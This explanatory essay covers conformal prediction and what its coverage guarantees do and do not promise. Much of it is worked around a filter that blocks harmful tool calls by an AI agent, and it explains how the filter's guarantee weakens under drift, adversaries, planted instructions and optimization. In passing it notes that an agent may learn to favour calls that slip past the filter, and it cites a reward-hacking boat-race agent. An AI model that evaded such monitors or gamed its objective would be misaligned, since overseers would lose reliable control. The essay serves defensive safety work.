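# Which AI failures distribution-free coverage guarantees can and cannot address

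## What a coverage guarantee promises

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that put a proven limit on how often a predictive model errs. The user chooses a tolerable error rate, for instance 1%, and supplies hundreds or thousands of cases with known correct answers. The method uses those cases to set a threshold on the model's output, and a theorem then bounds the probability that a new case falls outside that threshold. This bound is called a *coverage guarantee*. It is distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever probability distribution the data follow. It also holds for any model, including a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands. The only condition is that the data be exchangeable, which means roughly that the new cases and the known ones were equally likely to have come in any order.

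*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces conformal prediction to papers that Vovk, Gammerman and others wrote in 1998 and 1999, with forerunners in the statistics of the 1940s. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, followed in 2002. Much of the present interest comes from the difficulty of analyzing modern machine learning models directly. A network's own confidence figures are a poor substitute for such an analysis because, as *Conformal prediction for reliable AI* (Paoletti, 2025) points out, networks are often overconfident on wrong answers as well as right ones. Bayesian neural networks, which attach probabilities to the network's weights, depend on a good choice of prior and offer guarantees only in the limit of infinite data. Conformal methods treat the model's confidence as a raw score of unknown quality and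 measure how that score behaves on cases with known answers.

### The procedure

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains split conformal prediction with an image classifier. Given a photograph, the model estimates a probability for each possible class. The user sets aside a *calibration set* of n labeled photographs that were not used in training. The rest of the method has four steps.

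1. Define a score that is high when an answer fits a case badly. For the classifier, one minus the probability that the model gives to a class will do.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the *miss rate*, the probability of error that the user tolerates, and the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
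4. For a new case, score every possible answer and keep each one that scores at or below the threshold.

With 500 photographs and a miss rate α of 10%, the position is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, which rounds up to 451. If the 451st score is 0.8, the procedure keeps every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. The resulting set may contain a single class for a clear picture of a fox squirrel and three or four for a blurred one. The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with probability at least 1−α, which is 90% here.

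The proof depends on the n+1 in step 3. Simply taking the score below which 90% of the calibration scores lie, the 450th of 500, would leave the new case out of the count. Paoletti describes the correction as adding an infinitely high score to the calibration list in place of the new case's true score, which nobody knows yet. If α is very small for the number of calibration cases, the position exceeds n, the threshold becomes infinite and the procedure keeps every answer.

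### Why the guarantee holds

A list of random cases is *exchangeable* if every reordering of the list has the same joint probability. Cases drawn independently from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.) are exchangeable. So are cases drawn at random without replacement from a finite pool, such as entries taken in order from a shuffled log file.

Exchangeable cases need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two variables, each 0 or 1. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8, and (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. Swapping the variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the variables are exchangeable. But they are not independent, because a 0 in first place raises the probability of a 1 in second place from 1/2 to 3/4. Exchangeability rules out any systematic difference between positions in the list.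 The position that matters here is the last one, which belongs to the new case.

To prove the guarantee, we score the n calibration cases and the new case with its correct answer, using the same function for all n+1. Since the cases are exchangeable, so are their scores. If there are no ties, the new case's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1, and the probability that it is among the k lowest is k/(n+1). It is among the k lowest exactly when it does not exceed the k-th lowest calibration score, which is the procedure's threshold when k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. So the procedure keeps the correct answer with probability ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because of the rounding up.

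The same calculation shows that, without ties, coverage exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise coverage. The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the accuracy of the model, and it works for any n.

The argument relies on one fixed function scoring all n+1 cases. A model trained on the calibration cases tends to fit them better than it fits a new one, so the new score tends to rank high and the argument fails. This is why the split version keeps the training and calibration data apart. (Full conformal prediction, a more general version, uses all the data for both training and calibration, but requires retraining the model for every candidate answer.) An exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows a less obvious form of the same mistake, in which someone calibrates two finished models and then keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set.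 Neither model has trained on those cases, but the guarantee is still lost because the choice favors the calibration cases over the new one.

### A filter for an agent's tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tool calls, which are requests to do things such as run a command, send an email or change a database. Its operator may add a filter that gives each call a suspicion score before the call runs. The operator then has to decide how high a score must be for the filter to block the call.

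Say the operator has 999 calls that reviewers judged harmful and that were not used to build the filter. The operator scores them and sets the threshold at the 10th lowest suspicion score. The filter then blocks every call that scores at or above the threshold and lets the rest run. A *miss* is a harmful call that runs.

This is split conformal prediction with the order reversed, because a low suspicion score marks a bad fit with the answer "harmful". For α = 1% the position is 1000 × 0.99 = 990, and the 990th of 999 scores counting down from the most suspicious is the 10th counting up from the least. The same rank argument applies. A new harmful call scores below the threshold only if fewer than ten calibration calls score below it, which puts it among the ten least suspicious of 1,000. If the new call is exchangeable with the other 999, the probability of this is 10/1000, or 1%.

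Only nine of the 999 calibration calls lie below the threshold, a miss rate of about 0.90%. The gap between this rate and 1% allows for the future call.

The calibration set here contains only harmful calls, so the 1% refers to harmful calls. Angelopoulos and Bates describe calibrating one class at a time in this way for a medical classifier that must be correct on 95% of cancer cases and 95% of normal ones. The filter's guarantee doesn't limit the share of harmless calls it blocks. It also doesn't limit the share of harmful calls among those that run, which depends partly on how common harmful calls are.

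Paoletti's group at King's College London has started work on something close to this example, conformal guarantees for probes. Probes are small classifiers that detect unsafe behavior from a language model's internal activations. In November 2025, Paoletti described the project as being at an early stage.

### What the probability averages over

The 1% is an average over two random draws, the new call and the set of 999 calibration calls. If many operators each collected their own 999 calls from the same source and then received one new harmful call, about one operator in a hundred would miss it. The theorem guarantees only this average, and statisticians call such a guarantee *marginal*.

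In practice, an operator calibrates once. By chance, the 10th lowest score in that calibration set may be too high or too low. If it is too high, the filter will miss more than 1% of harmful calls for as long as the threshold stays in place. Nobody knows the true coverage for a particular calibration set, but we can work out in advance how coverage varies from one set to another.

The answer has a simple form, at least when the cases are i.i.d. and the scores have no ties. Since the procedure uses nothing but the ranks of the scores, one may pretend that the scores are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the k-th smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on that interval. Angelopoulos and Bates, who credit the result to Vovk, state it as follows:

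coverage for a fixed calibration set ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋ (rounded down).

For the filter, l is 10, so its coverage follows Beta(990, 10) and its true miss rate follows Beta(10, 990). The miss rate has a mean of 1% and a variance of α(1−α)/(n+2), which gives a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points, nearly a third of the mean. The true miss rate will lie between about 0.54% and 1.57% in nine out of ten calibration draws. It has about a 46% chance of exceeding 1% and about a 0.5% chance of exceeding 2%.

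This spread depends strongly on the size of the calibration set. The table applies the same formula to three sets, each with a guaranteed miss rate of 1%.

| Harmful calls in the calibration set | Threshold | Standard deviation of the true miss rate | Range in nine draws out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | lowest score | 0.99 points | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 999 | 10th lowest | 0.31 points | 0.54% to 1.57% |
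| 9,999 | 100th lowest | 0.10 points | 0.84% to 1.17% |

Angelopoulos and Bates advise that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. In their example, which uses a miss rate of 10%, that many cases typically keep coverage between 88% and 92%. At a miss rate of 1%, the spread is narrower in percentage points but much wider in proportion to the rate, so it should be recalculated before the advice is applied. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a simple exponential bound, e^(−2nΔ²), on the chance that coverage falls short of its target by Δ or more, but this bound can mislead. For the filter, it puts the chance of a shortfall of one percentage point or more at no more than 82%, while the exact distribution gives 0.5%.

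An operator who wants assurance about the one filter in use can ask for a stronger guarantee than the marginal one, namely that the true miss rate be at most 1% with, say, 95% probability over the draw of the calibration set. The method is the same, but the threshold is stricter. With 999 calls, the operator would set the threshold at the 5th lowest score instead of the 10th, and the true miss rate would then exceed 1% in only about 3% of calibration draws. The 6th lowest score would not be strict enough, because that figure would be between 6% and 7%. The lower threshold blocks more calls of every kind. Both guarantees are casually called a "1% guarantee", so anyone shown one needs to know which is meant, because the marginal guarantee leaves a nearly even chance that this particular filter misses more than 1%.

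The Beta result requires i.i.d. cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that exchangeability alone, which is enough for the marginal guarantee, is not enough here, because the calibration scores must settle around their true distribution as n grows, and scores that are only exchangeable may not. The result also applies only to split conformal prediction. For full conformal prediction, they prove that some choices of score produce coverage of exactly zero for a fraction of training sets close to α. The marginal guarantee still holds because coverage on the other training sets is high enough to keep up the average. The construction is artificial, but it shows how little a marginal guarantee can mean for a single deployed system when nothing else is known about it.

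### Limiting expected loss instead of a miss rate

A miss rate counts every miss equally. Often, though, some misses matter more than others, or an error is partial, as when a program outlining a tumor in a scan leaves out a fraction of the tumor's pixels. *Conformal risk control* extends the method to such cases by limiting the expected value of a loss.

The procedure needs a setting λ that runs from lenient to strict, and a loss ℓ that never exceeds some maximum B and never rises as λ becomes stricter. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration cases at setting λ. The method picks

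λ̂ = the smallest λ for which R̂(λ) ≤ α − (B − α)/n,

and the guarantee is that the expected loss on a new exchangeable case is at most α. In the example that Angelopoulos and Bates use, with B = 1, α = 0.1 and n = 1000, the average calibration loss has to come down to 0.0991 instead of 0.1.

The condition is equivalent to requiring that the sum of the calibration losses plus B, divided by n+1, be at most α. This is the average loss over all n+1 cases, assuming the new case has the maximum loss, B. If the new case's loss were known, one could choose the most lenient setting at which the true average over all n+1 cases is at most α, and by exchangeability the new case's expected loss would also be at most α. Using B instead gives a setting at least as strict, and a stricter setting never raises the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

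For the filter, reviewers might grade each harmful call from 0 to 1 by the damage it would do. The loss is the grade if the call runs and zero if the filter blocks it. With 999 calibration calls and α = 0.01, the operator may raise the threshold as long as the grades of the calls that would run add up to no more than 9. If every grade is 1, that allows nine misses, and the threshold is again the 10th lowest score. If the least suspicious calls all have a grade of 0.1, ninety of them may run. The miss rate is then about 9%, but the guarantee on expected damage still holds. Risk control treats many minor harms as equivalent to a few severe ones with the same total damage, which is reasonable for a spread of small harms but becomes doubtful as B grows very large.

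Some quantities of interest violate the condition that the loss never rises with strictness. One is the share of harmless calls among those the filter blocks. A lower threshold blocks more harmless calls and more harmful ones, so the share can rise or fall. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard procedure fails to keep the risk below its target on synthetic losses that can rise with strictness. The paper's replacement procedure starts from the strict end and relaxes λ only while every setting passed so far meets the target. Besides exchangeability, its guarantee requires that the losses vary smoothly with λ and that the chosen setting remain stable when one calibration case is swapped for another.

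### What the guarantee assumes

The filter's 1% guarantee holds only if the new harmful call is exchangeable with the 999 in the calibration set. This depends on how the calls arise, and no property of the filter can ensure it. Exchangeability is plausible when the operator has sampled the 999 at random from the same stream of calls that the filter will screen. It is much less plausible if the calibration calls come from last year's agent with a different set of tools, or if somebody is choosing new calls to get past the filter. Paoletti remarks that in practice the distribution changes more often than not.

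The labels must also be correct, because the proof applies to calls like those that reviewers *labeled* harmful. If some of the 999 calls are actually harmless, they will probably have low suspicion scores, which pull the threshold down and make the filter too strict. This causes more false alarms, but it is safe. Harmful calls that the reviewers failed to recognize are a more serious problem, since they are missing from the calibration set and are likely to look innocent to the filter too. If there are 50 unrecognized harmful calls for every 999 recognized ones, and all 50 score below the threshold, the filter misses about 60 of every 1,049 harmful calls, or 5.7%, while its guarantee remains valid for the recognized ones. Testing the filter on more calls labeled by the same reviewers would not reveal these extra misses.

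The guarantee does not assume a good model. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme example of a score that is pure noise. With ten classes and a 10% miss rate, an image classifier using such a score would return about nine randomly chosen classes for every photograph. This achieves the promised coverage, but the output is useless. Similarly, a filter could give each call a random suspicion score. Its threshold would sit at roughly the lowest 1% of scores, so it would block about 99% of both harmful and harmless calls. If an agent needs 200 harmless calls to finish a task, the filter would block about 198 of them.

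The guarantee therefore does not distinguish a good filter from a bad one. Two products may both have a valid 1% miss rate while one blocks 2% of harmless calls and the other blocks nearly all of them, so the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate on harmless calls. The same method can also limit false alarms. With 999 harmless calls as a separate calibration set, a rule that blocks only calls scoring above the 990th lowest score will block a new harmless call with probability at most 1%. The operator then has one threshold for misses and another for false alarms. If the false-alarm threshold is below the miss threshold, a single cutoff can meet both limits. With a weak model it will be above, and the operator must give up one limit or find a better score.

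## How to tell which failures a guarantee is about

A filter with a valid 1% miss rate and few false alarms may still do nothing about the failure its operator fears. Four questions help identify which failures a guarantee covers, and they apply to any claimed error rate, conformal or not.

1. What counts as an error, and is it the harm one fears?
2. What is the unit: an answer, a step, a whole task or a user?
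3. What does the average run over?
4. What determines which inputs arrive: chance, an adversary or the system itself?

A careful description of the guarantee should specify which error it covers, the unit in which that error is counted, and what the average is taken over. Where the inputs come from depends on the deployment, and the seller of a filter may not know that.

### The error and the unit

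The filter makes an error when it misses a call that reviewers, labeling each call on its own, would flag. This definition leaves out harm that only appears across several calls. An agent might read a customer list with one call, compress it with another and upload the archive with a third, and a reviewer who saw each call alone could pass all three. The definition also leaves out harm done in plain text, such as bad medical advice, because it involves no tool call.

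Errors that count equally may not be equally reversible. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be. Two agent runs can have the same probability of failure even though only one needs someone to intervene.

The filter's 1% is a rate per harmful call. An operator probably cares more about whole tasks, but a rate per call does not determine a rate per task. Lin and colleagues show this with a task of two steps that each succeed with probability 1/2. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time, but if one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/4, which is wrong in both cases.

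Suppose an agent has misunderstood its instructions and makes 20 harmful calls in one task, each with a 1% chance of getting past the filter. If a single missed call is enough to do the damage and the misses are independent, the chance of damage is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. It falls to 1% if the filter always misses all 20 or none, and rises to 20% if two misses never coincide. If all 20 calls must get through to do the damage, the chance is practically zero when the misses are independent and 1% when they always coincide.

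There is some evidence that outcomes within a task are correlated. When Lin and colleagues ran two models in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts through text, success at one step made success at the next more likely. This result comes from steps in ordinary tasks, so it is only suggestive about a filter's misses.

The unit also matters for calibration. Calls from the same session tend to resemble one another, so if the 999 harmful calls come from only 40 sessions, a call from a new session is not exchangeable with them. The calibration set may provide little more information than 40 calls from different sessions would.

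### What the average runs over

Because the filter's guarantee is marginal, its 1% is an average over every kind of harmful call, in the proportions that held at calibration. Low rates for some kinds can offset a high rate for another. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a clinic whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. Similarly, a vendor that pools harmful calls from all its customers can truthfully claim 1% for the pool even if a customer with unusual tools has a much higher rate.

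### What determines which inputs arrive

A *failure regime* is a class of failures defined by what determines which inputs the system meets. There are three.

- *Random error* is failure on an input that nobody selected for its tendency to cause failure. Inputs arrive as patients arrive at a hospital, and a recent sample from the same stream represents them well.
- An *adversarial user* is a person or program that searches for inputs on which the system fails. The searcher need not be a customer. Somebody who plants instructions on a web page for an agent to read also counts.
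- An *optimizing system* is an AI system whose training or use selects outputs for a high score on some objective. If outputs that slip past a check score well, selection favors them, even if nobody intended it.

The important difference is whether the choice of inputs depends on where the system fails. Adversaries and optimization push inputs toward the system's weak points. Under random error the distribution may still change, for instance because a new tool comes into use, but the change doesn't depend on where those weak points are.

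A record-coding assistant is a language model that reads hospital notes and proposes billing codes. The notes it receives depend on who gets sick and is admitted, so its failures are mostly random errors. But the kind of failure depends on the deployment and can change while the model stays the same. If doctors learn that certain phrases lead to better-paid codes and start using them, the assistant has adversarial users, even though nobody in the hospital would call it an attack.

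A public chatbot's filter is different even if nearly all of the chatbot's users are harmless. Its miss rate concerns harmful requests, and people who send those usually want an answer. They can reword a refused request and try again. The relevant figure is therefore the share of adversaries among people who send harmful requests, not among all users, and it may be close to one.

An autonomous agent can fail in all three ways. It may misread a file name by chance, obey an instruction that an attacker planted, or make a call that training has favored because such calls tend to run. Its earlier actions also affect what it encounters next, which is why, according to Lin and colleagues, exchangeability fails across an agent's steps. Before deciding how much to rely on the 1% figure for the tool-call filter, the operator has to ask where harmful calls would come from, because a calibration set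 of accidental deletions provides little evidence about calls caused by planted instructions.

### What a known departure costs

Deployment rarely matches calibration exactly, so it helps to know how fast the guarantee weakens. Let P be the distribution of harmful calls at calibration and Q their distribution in deployment. The *density ratio* M is the largest factor by which any kind of call is more probable under Q than under P. If the two distributions are the same, M is 1. Otherwise it is larger, and

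miss rate in deployment ≤ Mα.

Whatever threshold the calibration set produces, the calls that score below it are one kind of call, so they are at most M times as probable in deployment as at calibration. The same is therefore true on average over calibration sets. That average probability is at most α under the calibration distribution P, so it is at most Mα under the deployment distribution Q. The argument assumes that the new call is independent of the calibration set.

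For the filter, the 1% limit rises to 10% when M = 10 and to 100% when M = 100. A 100% limit guarantees nothing, because any filter meets it.

The miss rate reaches 10% only if the calls that have become ten times as common are exactly the ones the filter misses. If database calls become ten times as common and the filter misses 1% of them, as it does of all other calls, the overall rate stays at 1%. Under random error, a miss rate close to Mα would be an unlucky coincidence, but an adversary would try to cause it.

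*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of the same inequality for contaminated calibration data. It supposes that a fraction ε of the data comes from an arbitrary source, possibly an adversary, and that the rest has the same distribution as the new case. The miss rate is then at most α/(1−ε), which is Mα with M = 1/(1−ε). If M = 10, a tenth of the calibration calls can be treated as a sample from deployment. If M = 100, only a hundredth can, which is about ten of the 999, and those ten could all be at the bottom of the list, where the filter lets calls run.

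The inequality also applies to the vendor who pools customers. A group that makes up a share δ of all cases contributes δ times its own miss rate to the total, which is at most α. The group's miss rate is then at most α/δ, as Barber and colleagues (2019) show. This is the inequality with M = 1/δ. If the pool's miss rate is kept within 1%, a customer with 5% of the vendor's harmful calls could still have a miss rate as high as 20%. For a customer with 1% of the calls or less, the bound is at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

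An operator who can specify M can allow for it in advance by calibrating at α/M. To keep the miss rate at 1% with M = 10, the operator has to calibrate the filter to a miss rate of 0.1%, which puts the threshold at the lowest of the 999 scores. With M = 100, the operator would need at least 9,999 harmful calls for calibration. False alarms increase in both cases.

### New kinds of case and gradual drift

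M is infinite if deployment contains any kind of call that was absent at calibration, however rare. *Total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any kind of case, stays finite. If this distance is at most ρ, the miss rate is at most α + ρ, because the probability of a call below the threshold can rise by no more than ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) states the bound in this form for a method that stops optimization software early.

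The table compares the two bounds for α = 1%. In each row, the share of harmful calls that are of one kind changes, and the other kinds keep their relative proportions.

| Share at calibration → in deployment | M | Limit from Mα | ρ | Limit from α + ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 60% | 1.2 | 1.2% | 10 points | 11% |
| 2% → 20% | 10 | 10% | 18 points | 19% |
| 0.1% → 10% | 100 | none | 9.9 points | 10.9% |
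| 0% → 1% | infinite | none | 1 point | 2% |

The ratio gives the lower limit when the shares of familiar kinds of call change moderately, and the distance gives the lower limit when something rare or new appears. Both limits are valid, so an operator may use whichever is lower. Barber and colleagues (2022) note that an additive bound can be loose when the target rate is very low. With a 1% target, a shift of one percentage point doubles the limit.

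So far, all the calibration calls have come from one distribution. If calls drift from week to week, each of them may have its own. The main theorem of Barber and colleagues (2022) covers this case. It bounds the *coverage gap*, the amount by which coverage falls short of 1−α:

coverage gap ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the list of all n+1 scores and the distribution of the same list with the new case and calibration case i swapped. For exchangeable data, every dᵢ is zero. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. The user fixes the weights wᵢ in advance, each between 0 and 1. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary method, while smaller weights on older cases reduce the influence of data that no longer resemble the present.

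Barber and colleagues (2022) tested conformal prediction on electricity records from two Australian states, taken between 1996 and 1999. With a target of 90%, the ordinary method covered 85.2% of cases. Giving each record 1% less weight than the one after it raised coverage to 89.0%. When they shuffled the records, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so the order of the data accounts for most of the original shortfall.

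Weighting recent calls more heavily is harder at a 1% miss rate. The new call has weight 1 in the calculation, so if the other weights add up to less than 99, its share exceeds 1% and the filter has to block every call. Weights that shrink by 1% per step always add up to less than 99, however many calls there are. The scheme that worked for electricity would therefore block all of the agent's calls. To avoid this, the operator would have to give more weight to older calls, which drift may have made unrepresentative.

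### When nobody knows the departure

These bounds take M, ρ and the distances dᵢ as inputs, so they don't help an operator who has no idea how far the deployment data have shifted from the earlier data. Barber and colleagues (2022) call their result "meaningless" when the upper limit is extremely large. They add that if a new case comes from a distribution with no resemblance to the earlier data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. They call it an "important open question" whether one can tell from a particular data set that coverage will hold.

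*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) shows how large an unmeasured departure can be. The study calibrated five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. Four of the five met the target on test data from the original source, but coverage was between 20.6% and 24.7% on patients from a different data set. The random forest model missed 3.3% of cases on the first data and 79.4% on the second. Sampling error aside, this means ρ was at least 76 percentage points and M at least 24. But calculating these bounds requires patient outcomes, which a hospital about to deploy the model would not have had.

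A user can try to estimate the density ratio from a sample of deployment data and give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble it. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) warns that this "can fail dramatically" when the ratio has no upper limit or has to be learned from data. If many deployment cases are of a kind nearly absent from calibration, the few matching calibration cases get very large weights and can make the threshold much too high or too low. The paper proposes capping the estimated ratios and aiming for slightly higher coverage. This remedy applies only when the inputs change but the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same.

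The tool-call filter presents a further difficulty because its M refers only to harmful calls. The operator sees unlabeled calls, most of them harmless, and would have to review a great many to find out how the harmful ones have changed. Reviewing only the blocked calls would not be enough, because the filter let the harmful calls it missed run.

The alternative is to assume a limit openly. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) assumes bounds on the ratio between the two distributions and proves that coverage holds if the true ratio always stays within them. Otherwise, coverage may fall short by an amount that depends on how badly the bounds fail. For the filter, such a claim would be "at most 10%, provided that M is at most 10", and somebody would have to justify the limit of 10. Past month-to-month changes provide some basis for that under random error, but a poor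 one when an adversary can respond to the filter.

### Where the method's own researchers draw the line

Specialists in conformal prediction are often more modest about its scope than the papers that apply it. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, set out the main risks of AI systems and what the method can do about each. Their table comes to this, with a dash where they leave the entry blank:

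| Risk | What conformal prediction offers |
|---|---|
| Unreliable confidence figures | The coverage guarantee |
| Poor performance on changed data | Tests that detect the change |
| Failure on unusual cases | Detection of anomalies through the score |
| Predictions biased against a group | – |
| Worse performance for a group | Separate or adjusted calibration for groups |
| Misplaced human reliance on AI | Reliable prediction sets |
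| Objective misalignment | – |
| Security and privacy | – |
| Ethics, law and accountability | Reliable uncertainty measures for reporting |

Bellotti and Zhao use *objective misalignment* to mean that the objective given to a system differs from what people want. Their example is a boat-racing game in which an AI system trained for a high score drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A guarantee about predicted scores could have held throughout, because a high score was not an error. Bellotti and Zhao leave this problem to better task specification and validation, and they leave security to the field of computer security.

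Bellotti and Zhao leave security blank, but they define that risk as misuse or leakage of data, which is different from a user trying to get past a filter. They come closest to discussing adversarial inputs under unusual cases, where they mention that changing one pixel can upset an image classifier. Their remedy is a score that flags untypical inputs, but an attacker who chooses the pixel can also try to keep the picture typical. They suggest that future work might extend the method to some of the risks they leave blank.

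Even when coverage guarantees help with a failure, they mostly provide a warning. If observed coverage falls well below its target, the data were probably not exchangeable and the model may need rebuilding. This test is useful, but it can detect a change only after enough cases have arrived.

Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, collects four misreadings from medical papers, including that the method measures uncertainty for each individual patient, and that the score makes the method robust to a change in distribution or measures how strange a new case is in an absolute sense. This last point seems to conflict with the inclusion of anomaly detection in Bellotti and Zhao's table, though their main example uses a score designed for that purpose, which compares ship movements with their nearest neighbors in past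 data. An ordinary classifier's score comes from the model's own confidence, and a model can assign high confidence to an input unlike anything in its training data. Calibrating an anomaly detector on normal cases limits its false alarms but does not determine what share of strange cases it will catch.

Newer methods for making guarantees robust to distribution shift still need added assumptions, and missing this is the misreading that matters most for M and ρ. Hullman writes that even the least demanding method she knows of requires the user to choose a class of shifts to protect against, and that there is no "knowledge-free" way around violations of the usual conditions.

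Her last misreading is the opposite mistake of dismissing every conformal method because the simplest version guarantees only an average. The tool-call filter already goes beyond that version by calibrating on harmful calls alone. With enough labeled cases, its operator could also set separate thresholds for email, file and database calls, and hold each to 1%.

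## Checking a guarantee against random errors

Coverage guarantees are most useful against random errors. When nobody selects inputs for their tendency to cause failure, exchangeability depends mainly on how the operator collected the calibration cases and what has changed since then, and the operator can investigate both. A deployment that passes every check can still disappoint. Even when the guarantee is valid on average, one group of cases may have a far higher miss rate, or the average may be taken over steps when the operator cares about whole tasks.

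### Checks before deployment

The operator should first check how the calibration cases were sampled. For the tool-call filter, the 999 harmful calls should be a random sample of the harmful calls that the agent makes in real use. Because such calls are rare, the operator may want to add some that colleagues invented or that come from a public benchmark, but the guarantee then applies to the mixture of real and added calls. If the added calls are more blatant, the threshold will be too high for the real ones. Leaving out calls on which reviewers disagreed has a similar effect, since those are probably the hard cases.

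Later data can test this. Randomly splitting one pool into a calibration half and a test half can't, because the shuffling makes the two halves exchangeable whatever the pool contains. Suppose reviewers label another 999 harmful calls in the month after calibration. About ten of them should score below the threshold. If the two months are exchangeable, each of the lowest scores is about equally likely to come from either month, so finding at least 20 new calls below the tenth-lowest old one is like tossing 20 heads before the tenth tail, which has a probability of about 3%. Twenty or more misses would therefore be a good reason to recalibrate.

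The next check is whether the definition of "harmful" has changed. If reviewers decide in March that reading customer records without need is harmful, a calibration set from February has no such calls labeled harmful, and the 1% guarantee does not cover them.

Finally, the operator should check that the agent, the filter and the conditions of use are the same as at calibration. A new model version can change the calls the agent makes and the scores they receive. A change of context can also lower coverage. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment that calibrated four language models on questions they answered without seeing anyone else's answers, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage fell to 73.9% when the models were shown peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer. It held up in every other condition of the experiment, so the operator has to measure whether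 a particular change of context lowers coverage.

### A test that runs during deployment

A *conformal test martingale* tests exchangeability as each case arrives. It works like a series of bets that the cases are not exchangeable, and larger winnings mean stronger evidence that they are not.

The monitor starts with a capital of 1. For each new case, it ranks the new score among all the scores so far and converts the rank into a number p between 0 and 1, with a random adjustment within each rank. If the cases are exchangeable, p is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, for the same reason that the coverage guarantee holds, and it is independent of the earlier values. The monitor then multiplies its capital by f(p), where f is a nonnegative function chosen in advance that averages 1 over the range. Under exchangeability, the expected capital therefore stays at 1 and the probability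 that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so an operator who raises an alarm at 100 has at most that chance of a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

A simple bet is f(p) = 1 + ε(p − ½). With ε = 1 the capital grows when new scores are unusually high, with ε = −1 it grows when they are unusually low, and with ε = 0 it stays the same. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses the Simple Jumper, a rule that spreads the capital over these bets and keeps moving a small part of it between them. If every new score falls in the lower half of the earlier ones, the capital placed on ε = −1 grows by about 24% per case and is a hundred times larger after about 22 cases. In one of the paper's scenarios, the capital began to rise sharply soon after the data changed and eventually reached about 10⁷⁰, but it grew much less with some other choices of score. Standard methods for detecting a change rely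 on strong assumptions about the data before and after it (*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, 2017), but this test does not.

Capital can stay low even when the scores are not exchangeable. The bets above depend on whether scores go up or down, so they lose money if half the new scores become unusually high and the other half unusually low. The monitor also has to process the calibration scores first, because if it starts with the first deployed case, it cannot detect a difference between calibration and deployment that was there from the beginning.

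A more serious problem for the tool-call filter is that the monitor receives scores without labels. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is harmful, and that the filter blocks 99% of harmful calls and 1% of harmless ones. It then blocks about 1.1% of all calls. If every harmful call starts getting through, the blocked share falls to 1.0%. Even the best bet on this share would typically need nearly 100,000 calls to turn a capital of 1 into 100, and about a hundred harmful calls would run in the meantime. The operator could run the test on confirmed harmful calls instead, but somebody would have to keep reviewing calls to find them, including calls that the filter let through.

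### A harm budget for phone actions

In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a filter for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed action, given the user's goal and the current screen. Conformal risk control sets the highest score at which an action may run. For each rejected action, a second model, the Diagnostician, chooses whether to abort, ask the user to confirm, or make the agent reconsider. Steps from the same episode tend to be alike, so Feng and colleagues assigned each episode as a whole to the training, calibration or test data.

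On 1,075 held-out steps with a harm budget of 5%, the calibrated threshold let 89.95% of the steps run, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and executed. This is well within the budget but slightly odd, because the expected rate would be just below 5% if the steps were exchangeable and no scores were tied. The gap suggests tied scores near the threshold, correlated steps, or test steps that differ from the calibration steps.

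Another experiment in the paper used the same threshold but reported harm of 5.67%, which is over the budget. The share of steps that ran was also higher, at 93.30%, with 36 more steps running than before. The number of harmful steps that ran rose by 35. The most likely explanation is that this experiment included actions that the Guardian had rejected and the Diagnostician then let through. The calibration covered only the Guardian's decision. An operator whose filter sends blocked calls to a person or another model has the same problem, because the 1% does not include harmful calls that run after this second review.

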